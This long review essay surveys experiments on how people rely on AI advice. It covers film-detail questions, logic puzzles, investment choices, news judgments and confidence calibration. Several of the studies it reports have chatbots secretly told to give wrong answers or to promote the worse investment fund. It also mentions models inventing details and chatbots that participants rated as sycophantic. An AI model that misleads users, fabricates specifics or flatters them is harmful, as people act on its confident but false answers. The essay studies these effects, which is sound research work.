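The answer key accepts some easy guesses. Someone who typed "a car", "green" and "a cat" for the vehicle, the turtle and the pet would score 50% without seeing any of the films. People without advice or stakes averaged only 27.5%, so few can have guessed that well, but some of the answers that the advice replaced were guesses.

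The study scored both groups with the same answer key, and participants with advice could also guess, so the key's leniency alone can't explain why one group did worse. But vague answers score better under this key, and the advice encouraged specific ones.

The question about Monica's vehicle is the clearest example. All three stored replies name a car, but the low scores with advice imply that most people gave the make and that the coders marked it wrong. The researchers treated the commercial models the same way, reporting that all three failed this question even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 said the car was a Toyota and "a Toyota" is in the key.

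This rule is defensible, since "a car" is only vague while "a Fiat 500" is false, but it greatly affects the result. If the coders had accepted any car, someone who copied every reply would have scored 22%, or 28% with credit for the partly white uniform. That is close to the 27.5% that people scored without advice. People without advice who guessed the wrong make would also have gained, so some gap would probably remain. If the key had instead required a Toyota, people without advice would have lost every point they earned by typing "a car", which would also have narrowed the gap.

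The claim that people were right "about a third as often" therefore depends partly on how the researchers scored a single question. The paper gives only average accuracy across all six questions, so readers can't tell how much. The scoring doesn't affect the measure of judgment suspension, because "a car" and "a Fiat 500" both count as attempts to answer.

### Whether people gave up answers they knew

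The researchers never recorded what a participant would have answered before seeing the advice. They infer the loss of right answers from group averages.

Random assignment supports a limited inference about the effect of advice. Without advice, the group that received it would have scored about 27.5%, so that group must have lost at least two-thirds of its right answers. By the same reasoning, at least 94% of the responses in Study 1b that would have been "I don't know" became attempts to answer.

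These figures don't show what people were thinking. Marcoccia and colleagues write that people abandoned answers they "knew, or could have reached", and the second half of that phrase is needed because a lost right answer could come from someone who remembered the cat but switched to "falcon", or from someone who didn't know the answer and would have typed "a cat" only as a reasonable guess.

The Next Web reports that some participants who would have been right on their own asked the AI and "became wrong". The averages support the claim that some would have been right on their own, but "became" suggests that they changed their minds, which nobody observed.

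### Six questions about films

All the questions in the study concern visual details in films. The researchers acknowledge this, but see no reason for the effect to be limited to films, because their explanation depends on an answer being available and fluent. They also report that the effect held for both famous and obscure films.

The paper does not report results for individual questions, but the averages give some evidence about them. In Study 4, people with advice and no stakes declined 1.2% of all questions. Even if all of those responses had come on one of the six questions, people would have declined it only about 7% of the time, so "I don't know" must have been rare on every question. How common it was on each question without advice is unknown, so the effect could still have been much larger for some films than for others.

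The study used a large sample of people (3,132) but only six questions. The researchers averaged each person's six responses before running their tests, so their p-values and standard errors measure how much the results might change with different people, but not with different questions. This is a serious limit for the accuracy results, which depend heavily on how one vehicle is scored.

The film questions also asked about details on which hardly anyone is an expert, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. Wolczynski and colleagues review evidence that novices tend to follow advice even when it is poor, while experts tend to reject even good advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, are more likely than novices to ignore correct advice from an AI. The film results are therefore a better guide to how people behave outside their own field than to how a doctor or an accountant behaves at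 work.

### Small stakes, unrecorded searches and coding by the authors

The researchers say they don't know whether larger payments, or a risk to someone's reputation, would bring back more "I don't know" responses. They also want the experiment repeated where errors have real consequences. Feedback may matter as much as the size of the payment. Wharton Executive Education reports that people in Shaw and Nave's research were far more likely to override wrong advice when they were paid for accuracy and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The film experiments apparently offered no such feedback.

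The authors acknowledge that they didn't record whether participants looked anything up. This omission weakens their conclusion that people can use their own judgment when motivated.

The two authors who coded the responses don't mention hiding the conditions from themselves. Doing so would have been difficult, since an answer like "a capuchin monkey" reveals its condition. Their near-total agreement is only partly reassuring, because two people who expect the same result can share a bias.

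This is a minor worry for judgment suspension. Recognizing "I don't know" or a blank takes little interpretation, and the coders would have had to misread about a third of the baseline responses to create a 30-point gap. Coders have more discretion when judging accuracy. An independent team could recode the public data fairly easily, and the uniform and the car would be good places to start.

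## Other experiments with wrong advice and with human advisers

In the film experiments, the advice always came from an AI and was nearly always wrong. Experiments with logic puzzles, investments and machine-written news give a better idea of how people respond when an AI is sometimes right, and whether they treat a human adviser differently.

### An AI that was secretly right or wrong

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School posted three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (a trial is one person facing one question). They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would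 make the bat alone cost $1.10.

Each participant typed in answers to seven puzzles. Those in the AI groups could open a chat window and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. For each puzzle, hidden instructions chosen at random made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, along with a short explanation. Participants were free to reject its answer.

The table shows the results of Studies 1 and 3 in percent. The middle columns cover all puzzles on which the AI was set to be right or wrong, even if people never opened the chat. The last column covers only the puzzles on which people opened it.

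| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed wrong advice after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 79.8 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 80.0 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 57.7 |

The two figures quoted for how often people accepted the wrong answers are about 80%, from Study 1 alone, and 73.2%, from all three experiments combined. The second is lower partly because it includes the people in Study 3 who had incentives and feedback.

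Both figures cover only the puzzles on which people asked for advice. In Study 1, people opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles for which the AI was set to be wrong. When they did, they followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they asked for and followed wrong advice on 42% of all such puzzles.

People were much more willing to ask for advice on questions about films. In Study 2 of the film experiments, participants with no money at stake requested it on 91% of the questions. A likely reason is that people can try to work out the price of a ball, but they can't work out the color of a uniform in a film they haven't seen.

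That difference may also explain why wrong advice did more harm in the film experiments. It reduced the number of right answers by about two-thirds for films, but by only about 30% for the puzzles.

### Whether copying an answer means surrendering to it

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool but keeps thinking. In trials where participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, the researchers counted following its answer as surrender and replacing it with the correct answer as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these trials counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one.

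The answers alone don't justify these labels. The AI's wrong answer was the one people are most tempted to give on their own. If someone had already decided on 10 cents and opened the chat to check, the AI would have given the same answer, and Shaw and Nave would have counted this as surrender. "Offloading" is also an odd name for cases in which a person rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

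In Study 1, people copied wrong advice on 42% of the puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong, but their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people without AI. These averages suggest that roughly two-thirds of the copied errors replaced answers that would also have been wrong, assuming the advice affected only those who asked for it.

The film experiments are more informative on this point because few people would have thought of the AI's wrong answers, such as a capuchin monkey, on their own. But a copied answer still doesn't show whether the person considered it before typing it.

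Shaw and Nave found that people used some judgment. In Study 1, participants who asked for advice followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, each one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Higher scores on a short intelligence test were associated with lower odds. The trust result fits the idea that people come to the task with expectations about AI, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

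### Confidence with and without the AI

People were more confident when they had access to the AI, although it was wrong about half the time. In Study 1, participants rated their overall confidence at the end of the test, averaging 65 out of 100 without AI and 77 with it. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

That 12-point rise is much smaller than the 46-point gap in the film experiments, mainly because the baselines were different. Without advice, people were 65% sure of their answers to the puzzles but only 30% sure of those about films. With AI, the averages were nearly identical, at 77% and 76%. This may be a coincidence, since one is a single rating for the whole test and the other is an average of six ratings.

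Some of the added confidence in Study 1 was justified. The AI was right about half the time, and people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people without it. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew only from about 20 percentage points to about 26, compared with an increase from 2 points to 66 in the film experiments.

Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after each puzzle, which is closer to what Marcoccia and colleagues did. Confidence averaged 82 when the AI was available, and it hardly differed between puzzles where the AI was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong. Accuracy was 74% when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong, so people were overconfident by more than 40 points on the puzzles where it was wrong. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

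### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who asked the AI and got wrong advice followed it about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). But in the pooled data, rejecting wrong advice and then answering correctly was rarer under time pressure, while rejecting it and still answering incorrectly was more common.

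A fast, accurate AI greatly helped people under time pressure. Those who opened the chat at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the AI, so they may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

In Study 3, one group earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling when the AI was wrong, not just more suspicious of it.

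Even so, incentives and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice. They raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle without AI and by 15 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Compared with having no AI, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points without incentives and feedback, and by 19 points with them. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance, because each person had only one puzzle without AI. The two groups lost almost the same share of their right answers, 28% and 29%.

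Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but don't eliminate it. The figures also fit a more general explanation, that people who try harder do better on every kind of puzzle. In the film experiments, by contrast, money mainly helped people who received wrong advice.

Study 3 cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback, because the same participants received both. The feedback may have mattered more, because someone who follows the AI and immediately learns that the answer was wrong has a good reason to check the next one.

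### What Shaw and Nave did not measure

Shaw and Nave did not measure judgment suspension in the puzzle experiments. They recorded whether people consulted the AI, whether people followed it, whether people were right and how confident people were, but not whether anyone would have preferred not to answer. In Study 2, running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

Their payment rule also paid people for right answers and charged them nothing for wrong ones, so the best strategy was to answer every question, however unsure they were. Marcoccia and colleagues charged people for mistakes in the groups with stakes, so saying "I don't know" could save them money.

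Adding an "I don't know" option to the puzzles might not have changed much. The tempting answers make people feel that they know, which is why participants without AI were 65% confident while getting 46% right. A wrong AI mostly confirmed mistakes that these people were already inclined to make. In the film experiments, many people knew that they didn't know, and a wrong AI often gave an answer to people who would otherwise have admitted to having none.

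### ChatGPT, other students and language experts

Shaw and Nave, like Marcoccia and colleagues, had no human adviser for comparison. Fu and Hanaki (2024) compared ChatGPT with human advisers in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. According to the paper's February 2026 revision, they showed students news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model. The students estimated how much of each article a human had written, received an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student in the same session, and could then revise their own.

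Fu and Hanaki measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people moved their own estimates toward the adviser's. Students gave ChatGPT more weight than they gave their peers. This was reasonable, because ChatGPT's estimates were better and students who received them did better.

The advice in this experiment was just an estimate, without the polished prose that Marcoccia and colleagues think partly explains people's trust, so the students' preference for ChatGPT must have come mainly from their beliefs about it. Fluent wording may still add to people's trust, but they can favor an AI without it. ChatGPT also had an advantage here that it wouldn't have on a question about a film, since people would naturally suppose that one language model can recognize the work of another.

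In an additional experiment, Fu and Hanaki added advice from experts in linguistics. Students relied on the experts more than on other students. Reliance on the experts was lower than reliance on ChatGPT had been in the main experiment, but higher than it was in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki suspect that people's beliefs about AI detection had changed between the two experiments. If so, no single experiment can settle whether people rely more on AI or on human advisers, because the answer depends on AI's reputation at the time.

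They also looked separately at whether students used the advice at all and how far they moved toward it, two decisions that the weight of advice combines. When the advice was further from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the way. Most of the film questions involve only the decision whether to use the advice, so large disagreements might produce more copying on them than the usual research on numerical estimates suggests.

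### Professionals and their own first opinion

Professionals have more knowledge than students to weigh against an AI's advice, and they may also view the AI differently. Fu and Hanaki's review of earlier research cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which experts often relied less on algorithms than on people who were not experts. That would protect them from an algorithm's mistakes but also keep them from using its good advice.

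When professionals see the advice seems to matter. In a 2025 study of diagnosis by Yin and colleagues, physicians performed best when they saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, and worst when they had no AI advice at all. This supports the idea that people should commit to their own answer before seeing advice. But the advice in that study was good enough to help overall, so we can't tell from it how well an initial diagnosis protects against wrong advice.

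Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, as evidence that regularly deferring to AI can weaken their performance when they work without it. That study was observational, so it is weaker evidence about causes than a randomized experiment would be, but it points to a possible harm from repeated use that a single session with six film questions could not detect.

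### Advisers that recommended the worse investment

The German study *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between bad advice from an AI and bad advice from humans. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. Some first talked to a chatbot that promoted either the better or the worse fund. Others got advice from a person with a financial incentive.

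Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,700 people. The share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one, which is below the 50% expected from chance. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share rose by more than 20 percentage points.

Bad advice may seem to have had the stronger effect because it could lower the share of good choices by up to 64 points, while good advice could raise it by only 36. On net, bad advice reversed nearly half of the good choices, and good advice corrected more than half of the bad ones. By this measure, people were at most slightly better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice.

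Participants in this experiment had enough information to judge the advice, unlike with the films. One fund paid more whatever happened, so a careful comparison would have shown that the advice was bad. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not change the chatbot's influence.

The human advisers also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but Greubel and colleagues found them significantly less effective than the chatbot. This is good evidence that an AI can mislead people more than a person does in the same role. It doesn't show that people give in more readily because they know the adviser is an AI, since a chatbot and a person also make different arguments.

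In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. The chatbots offered more facts than the human advisers, and more often gave their opinion and justified their recommendations. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree.

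Despite these ratings, people's decisions about donating were no different whether they got advice from a chatbot, from a human or not at all. One reason may be that people can consult their own values when deciding whether to donate, but have nothing similar to rely on when asked about an unfamiliar film. The result suggests that people's ratings of how convincing an adviser is may not reliably show how much the adviser influences them.

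### Disliking AI and following it anyway

In November 2026, Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. AI and human advice changed people's decisions by about the same amount, regardless of which kind of adviser they said they preferred.

Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two earlier experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, in which people said which adviser they preferred and then played an investment game for real money. They received advice from an AI or a human over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. The many rounds show how people use advice repeatedly, whereas the film experiments had only six questions.

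According to a Russian-language news article, Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые*, dislike of AI doesn't reduce its influence because, when people make a decision, their sense that the advice is useful outweighs their dislike of its source. If that is right, someone who says in a survey that they distrust chatbots may still type in a chatbot's answer when they have none of their own.

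Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, looked for a bias against AI in a preregistered online experiment. Participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favor the human answers. This comes fairly close to the test of labels that the film experiments lacked, although judging someone else's answer is not the same as adopting it.

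### How much of the deference is specific to AI

Human advice changed people's decisions in the investment experiments, even when the adviser was promoting the worse fund. Human advisers could therefore probably make people stop saying "I don't know" about films, as an AI can.

An AI might still have the larger effect. Students gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT than to advice from other students, and the chatbot in Germany was more persuasive than the paid human advisers. Kappes and colleagues found no such advantage. These results are compatible if people respond mainly to how competent an adviser seems and how good its arguments sound. An AI would then influence people more than a human adviser would if it had a reputation for doing the task well or made a fuller case, and about as much otherwise.

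AI is likely to have an advantage on questions like those about the film. Fu and Hanaki cite research showing that people are more averse to algorithms on subjective tasks than on objective ones, and a question about the color of a shirt is objective. The model's replies also included invented details, such as the exact make and year of a car, that a friend with a vague memory would be unlikely to offer. A human adviser who wrote equally detailed replies might be just as persuasive.

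Most of these experiments required a choice or an estimate, so people with no idea had to guess, and taking even doubtful advice can be better than guessing. In the film experiments, people followed the AI even though they could write "I don't know" without penalty. The experiments with human advisers don't show whether people would be as ready to take another person's answer when they could write "I don't know" instead.

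## Experiments in which the AI is usually right

If an AI is right nine times in ten, a person who gives its answer instead of saying "I don't know" will usually be better off. Marcoccia and colleagues write that nobody has tested whether a reliable AI would reduce "I don't know" responses as much as theirs did. It probably would, because people given wrong advice with money at stake still had an average confidence of about 74 in their answers, well above the 50% at which answering pays, and they have no obvious reason to be less sure of an AI that is right.

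The harder question is which answers people would still withhold. Even a good AI is sometimes wrong, and saying "I don't know" is most useful then. The main experiments with better AI don't show this directly, because they required a judgment on every question. They do measure how well people's confidence matches their results when the AI mostly helps, and whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

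### Higher scores and the same overestimate

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, an entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had a ChatGPT-4o window beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. They rated their confidence after every answer and at the end estimated how many they had got right.

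Participants with ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had solved 9.5 of the same problems without AI. But the participants with ChatGPT thought they had solved 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5 problems, which the paper rounds to four.

This looks like evidence that AI makes people overrate themselves, and Aalto University, where the lead researchers work, announced it that way in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second study points to a different conclusion. This time the researchers recruited their own comparison group and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

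| Group | Participants | Problems solved, of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and self-estimates by 3.5, so people seem to have had a fair idea of how much it helped them but overestimated their own ability to begin with. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited 250 people for each group but excluded many more from the group without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly.

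The confidence ratings after each answer make the AI look even better. In Study 2, average confidence works out at about 85 with AI, when people got 67% right, and about 75 without it, when they got 49% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore about 18 points with AI and 27 without. In the film experiments, wrong advice widened this gap from 2 points to 66.

People's confidence when using AI seems to vary much less than the AI's accuracy. Average confidence was 76 in the film experiment, 77 in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment and 85 here, while the share of right answers was 10%, 51% and 67%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and rating methods differed, but it suggests that people's trust in a chatbot is fairly fixed. Whether they end up overconfident would then depend mostly on how good the chatbot is at the task.

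The participants did overrate ChatGPT itself. In Study 1, they guessed afterwards that it would have solved about 17 or 18 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. When asked how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, and some of them said they "blindly trusted" it. Aalto University says people usually sent only one message per problem, but the paper's total of 11,944 messages averages 2.4 per problem, so a minority must have sent a lot more.

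AI made almost no difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means they are perfect. The average was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Someone with a score near 0.6 who said "I don't know" whenever their confidence was low would avoid a few mistakes but also give up many right answers.

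### Weak performers, strong performers and people who know about AI

People who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their score the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared when people used AI. They reached this conclusion with a statistical model in which

chance of solving a problem = Φ(θ)

share a person thinks they solved = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

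Here θ is the person's skill, b is the group's general tendency to overestimate, and σ is how poorly people in the group know their own skill. The function Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. A σ greater than 1 pulls everyone's estimate toward the middle, raising the estimates of weak performers and lowering those of strong ones.

In Study 1, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI. With AI, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Under the model, these figures mean that a person who solves 5 of the 20 problems would guess about 8 in either group, while a person who solves 15 would guess about 14 without AI and 17 with it. So the effect disappeared because strong performers began to overestimate too, not because weak performers became better judges of themselves.

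The raw averages are less clear. With AI, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves by 4.5 problems and the highest by 1.7, although someone who solved 16 of the 20 problems could overestimate by at most 4.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on the study, offers an explanation. A person's work is normally a reasonable guide to their competence. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's because the system supplies part of the competence, so neither the novice nor anyone else can judge the novice's skill from the result.

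Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence." "Brings" is too strong. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so technical knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People also rated their own knowledge on a questionnaire, and someone inclined to give themselves high marks would do so on both the questionnaire and the logic problems, even if knowing about AI had no effect on anyone's judgment.

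Self-reported technical knowledge of AI had no significant link with scores in either study, which is still a reason not to expect too much from teaching people how AI works.

### When the wording shows how sure the model is

People might judge an AI's answers better if they knew the model's confidence in them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each possible answer. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

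The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, had 301 participants, who judged 40 questions each. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range from confident to doubtful, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. This is less accurate than in normal use, but it gave participants a real mixture of right and wrong answers to tell apart, which the film experiments did not.

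When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy and how well people's confidence does. They also found a discrimination gap, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence and about 0.6 for people's. The models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it was missing from the text that people read.

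In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length, from the answer alone to a long explanation. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same is true of the film questions, the details the model invented, such as the make of a car or the shape of a birthmark, may have made its replies more convincing.

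Matching the wording to the model's own confidence narrowed both gaps for all three models. The researchers' university describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence (UC Irvine, 2025), but participants saw each kind of wording on both confident and doubtful answers. The researchers created the match afterwards by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect, but no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

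Being better able to judge the model's answers did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Selecting the well-matched wording made no difference to their accuracy, since knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who doesn't have a better one.

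An "I don't know" option would change that. Suppose an AI answers ten questions. It says it is sure about six and gets five of those right, and says it is unsure about the other four and gets one right. Each right answer earns 10 cents, each wrong answer loses 10 cents, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A person who copies all ten answers gets six right and four wrong and earns 20 cents. A person who copies the six sure answers and writes "I don't know" for the rest gets five right and one wrong and earns 40 cents. The second person earns more by using the AI's stated doubts, despite knowing no more about the questions and giving one fewer right answer.

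The film experiments let people answer "I don't know", but the AI's advice never expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues tested advice that expressed doubt, but without an "I don't know" option. Combining the two would be a simple way to find out whether people stop answering "I don't know" whenever an AI gives an answer, or only when it sounds sure.

### Using good advice too little and bad advice too much

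The University of Milano-Bicocca study of seven artificial advisers seems to contradict all this, because its participants gave good advice too little weight. A lot of the difference comes from the task. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants watched a cloud of about 55 dots for half a second. Some of the dots moved together, and participants marked their direction and rated their own confidence. They then saw the adviser's direction and confidence, and could adjust their answer before learning the correct direction. They did this 54 times with each adviser.

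The researchers built the advisers from each participant's own results. One was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant, one was right 20 points less often, and one was a copy of the participant in every respect. The researchers also calculated the best possible final answer for every trial from everything the participant knew at that moment, to find out how much better people could have done.

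A simplified version of that calculation helps to explain how people can use advice both too little and too much. If two people estimate a direction independently, and neither leans consistently to one side, the best weight to give the adviser is

own error² ÷ (own error² + adviser's error²)

where the errors are typical sizes. If you are usually off by 20 degrees and the adviser by 10, the best weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. If the adviser is usually off by 40 degrees, it is 400 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2. Someone who always splits the difference uses the first adviser too little and the second too much, without changing their behavior at all.

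The participants in the dot experiments gave better advisers more weight but didn't adjust enough, which helps to explain why they lost the most with the best advisers.

The formula also suggests why people copied so much in the film experiments. A person who has never seen *Momo* has a very large error of their own about the turtle, so the best weight on any adviser they believe to be competent is close to 1.

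Feedback matters too. People in the dot experiments saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how good each adviser was, which the film participants apparently couldn't do.

Both errors can occur in the same experiment. The people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overrated it by about four problems, and scored 13.0 and 13.3 in the two studies, slightly less than the 13.65 it averaged alone. They trusted it too much in general, but would still have done a little better by copying it every time. Fernandes and colleagues point out that 55% of the participants in Study 1 beat ChatGPT's average. This is weaker evidence of good teamwork than it sounds, because ChatGPT's score presumably varied from run to run, so someone who only copied its answers could also beat the average by luck.

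### Four weeks with an accurate chatbot

People who get good answers from an AI for weeks might learn from it, or they might get out of practice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this at the MIT Media Lab with news items, each a headline with a picture. Half were real and half were AI-generated fakes. The study had three sessions, two weeks apart. Of the 105 people who started, 77 finished all three, and the researchers analyzed 67 after excluding 10 who had failed attention checks.

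In each session, participants judged four items on their own, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so its advice was about as reliable as they could make it.

Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items on their own just after using it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, which people increasingly mistook for real.

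The decline is the difference between two tests that participants took right after a chatbot session. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* correctly describes it as a decline in performance immediately after using AI, but MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* mistakenly compares the week 4 result with performance "before the study started". Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before using the chatbot. On those tests, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7.

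The clearest harm was short-lived. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were either tired or had got used to relying on the chatbot a few minutes earlier, and that they partly recovered between sessions. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with judging news items over the month could also explain the drop in scores.

The study establishes fairly well that four weeks of correct answers with explanations didn't make people better at spotting fakes on their own. Even so, about a quarter of them came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them.

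The way the chatbot talked may have affected people's accuracy. In conversations about fake items, when the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate at the time but more accurate afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). When it asked how confident they were, they tended to be less accurate afterwards (−0.42), which is some reason to doubt that prompting people to reflect will fix overconfidence. These correlations were picked from a long list of conversational habits, which the researchers did not assign at random, so they are better treated as ideas for the next experiment than as advice for designers.

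### Warnings, feedback and answering first

The usual remedy for overreliance is a short written warning. In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, the screen displayed a warning that "GenAI systems can make mistakes" and a suggestion to check important information. People who took the advice still tended to miss the step the researchers had removed. Everyone offered advice in the first of those studies saw the warning, so it can't show whether they would have missed the step more often without it. In the experiment with 400 people, which did test a permanent disclaimer, such measures could reduce reliance but generally didn't help people recognize bad advice.

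A more ambitious approach is to give people feedback on their own judgment. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) divided 704 people into five groups. One worked without AI, one had AI alone, and the other three had AI plus feedback meant to help them monitor their own thinking, a reward for effort, or both. The feedback reduced how much people handed over to the AI, but it didn't significantly change how well they predicted their scores on a final test or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

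People in all five groups scored higher on that test than they had predicted, by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a question. Working with AI therefore does not always lead people to overestimate themselves. They may be more modest when predicting a test score than when looking back on answers that an AI has just helped with.

Having people answer before they see the advice should protect what they already know, but it could also make them cling to their mistakes. People in the dot experiments answered first, and they did give good advice too little weight. People in the MIT study also answered first, but they changed their minds in 81% of the conversations where they were wrong, and kept their answer 99% of the time when they were right. An adviser that gives reasons and evidence can evidently overcome a first opinion more easily than one that only draws a line on a screen.

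Neither experiment compared answering first with seeing the advice first, and the MIT chatbot never argued for a wrong answer on purpose. The study of physicians by Yin and colleagues is better evidence for answering first, but not for its value against wrong advice. None of the three studies shows whether someone who first wrote "I don't know" would stick to it after reading a fluent answer.

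## Surveys and evidence from everyday use

In the film experiments, people could write "I don't know" anonymously and without embarrassment. At work, admitting ignorance can lower a person's standing, and surveys published in 2026 suggest that workers think AI has made this worse.

The largest is a November survey by Use.ai, which questioned 10,417 working adults in North America, Latin America, Europe and Australia. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes Use.ai as an AI aggregation platform, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) reports that 56% said AI makes it feel "riskier" to admit not knowing something at work. About half (49%) said that managers and colleagues expect them to have asked AI before asking a person, and 37% admitted to having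 pretended to know something at work in the previous six months.

If the respondents were a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. But Canadian HR Reporter doesn't explain how Use.ai found them, and even a large sample can be unrepresentative. The article also doesn't give the exact questions. The wording matters because "riskier" is a comparison with some earlier time, and a question that mentions AI as the reason suggests the cause to the respondent.

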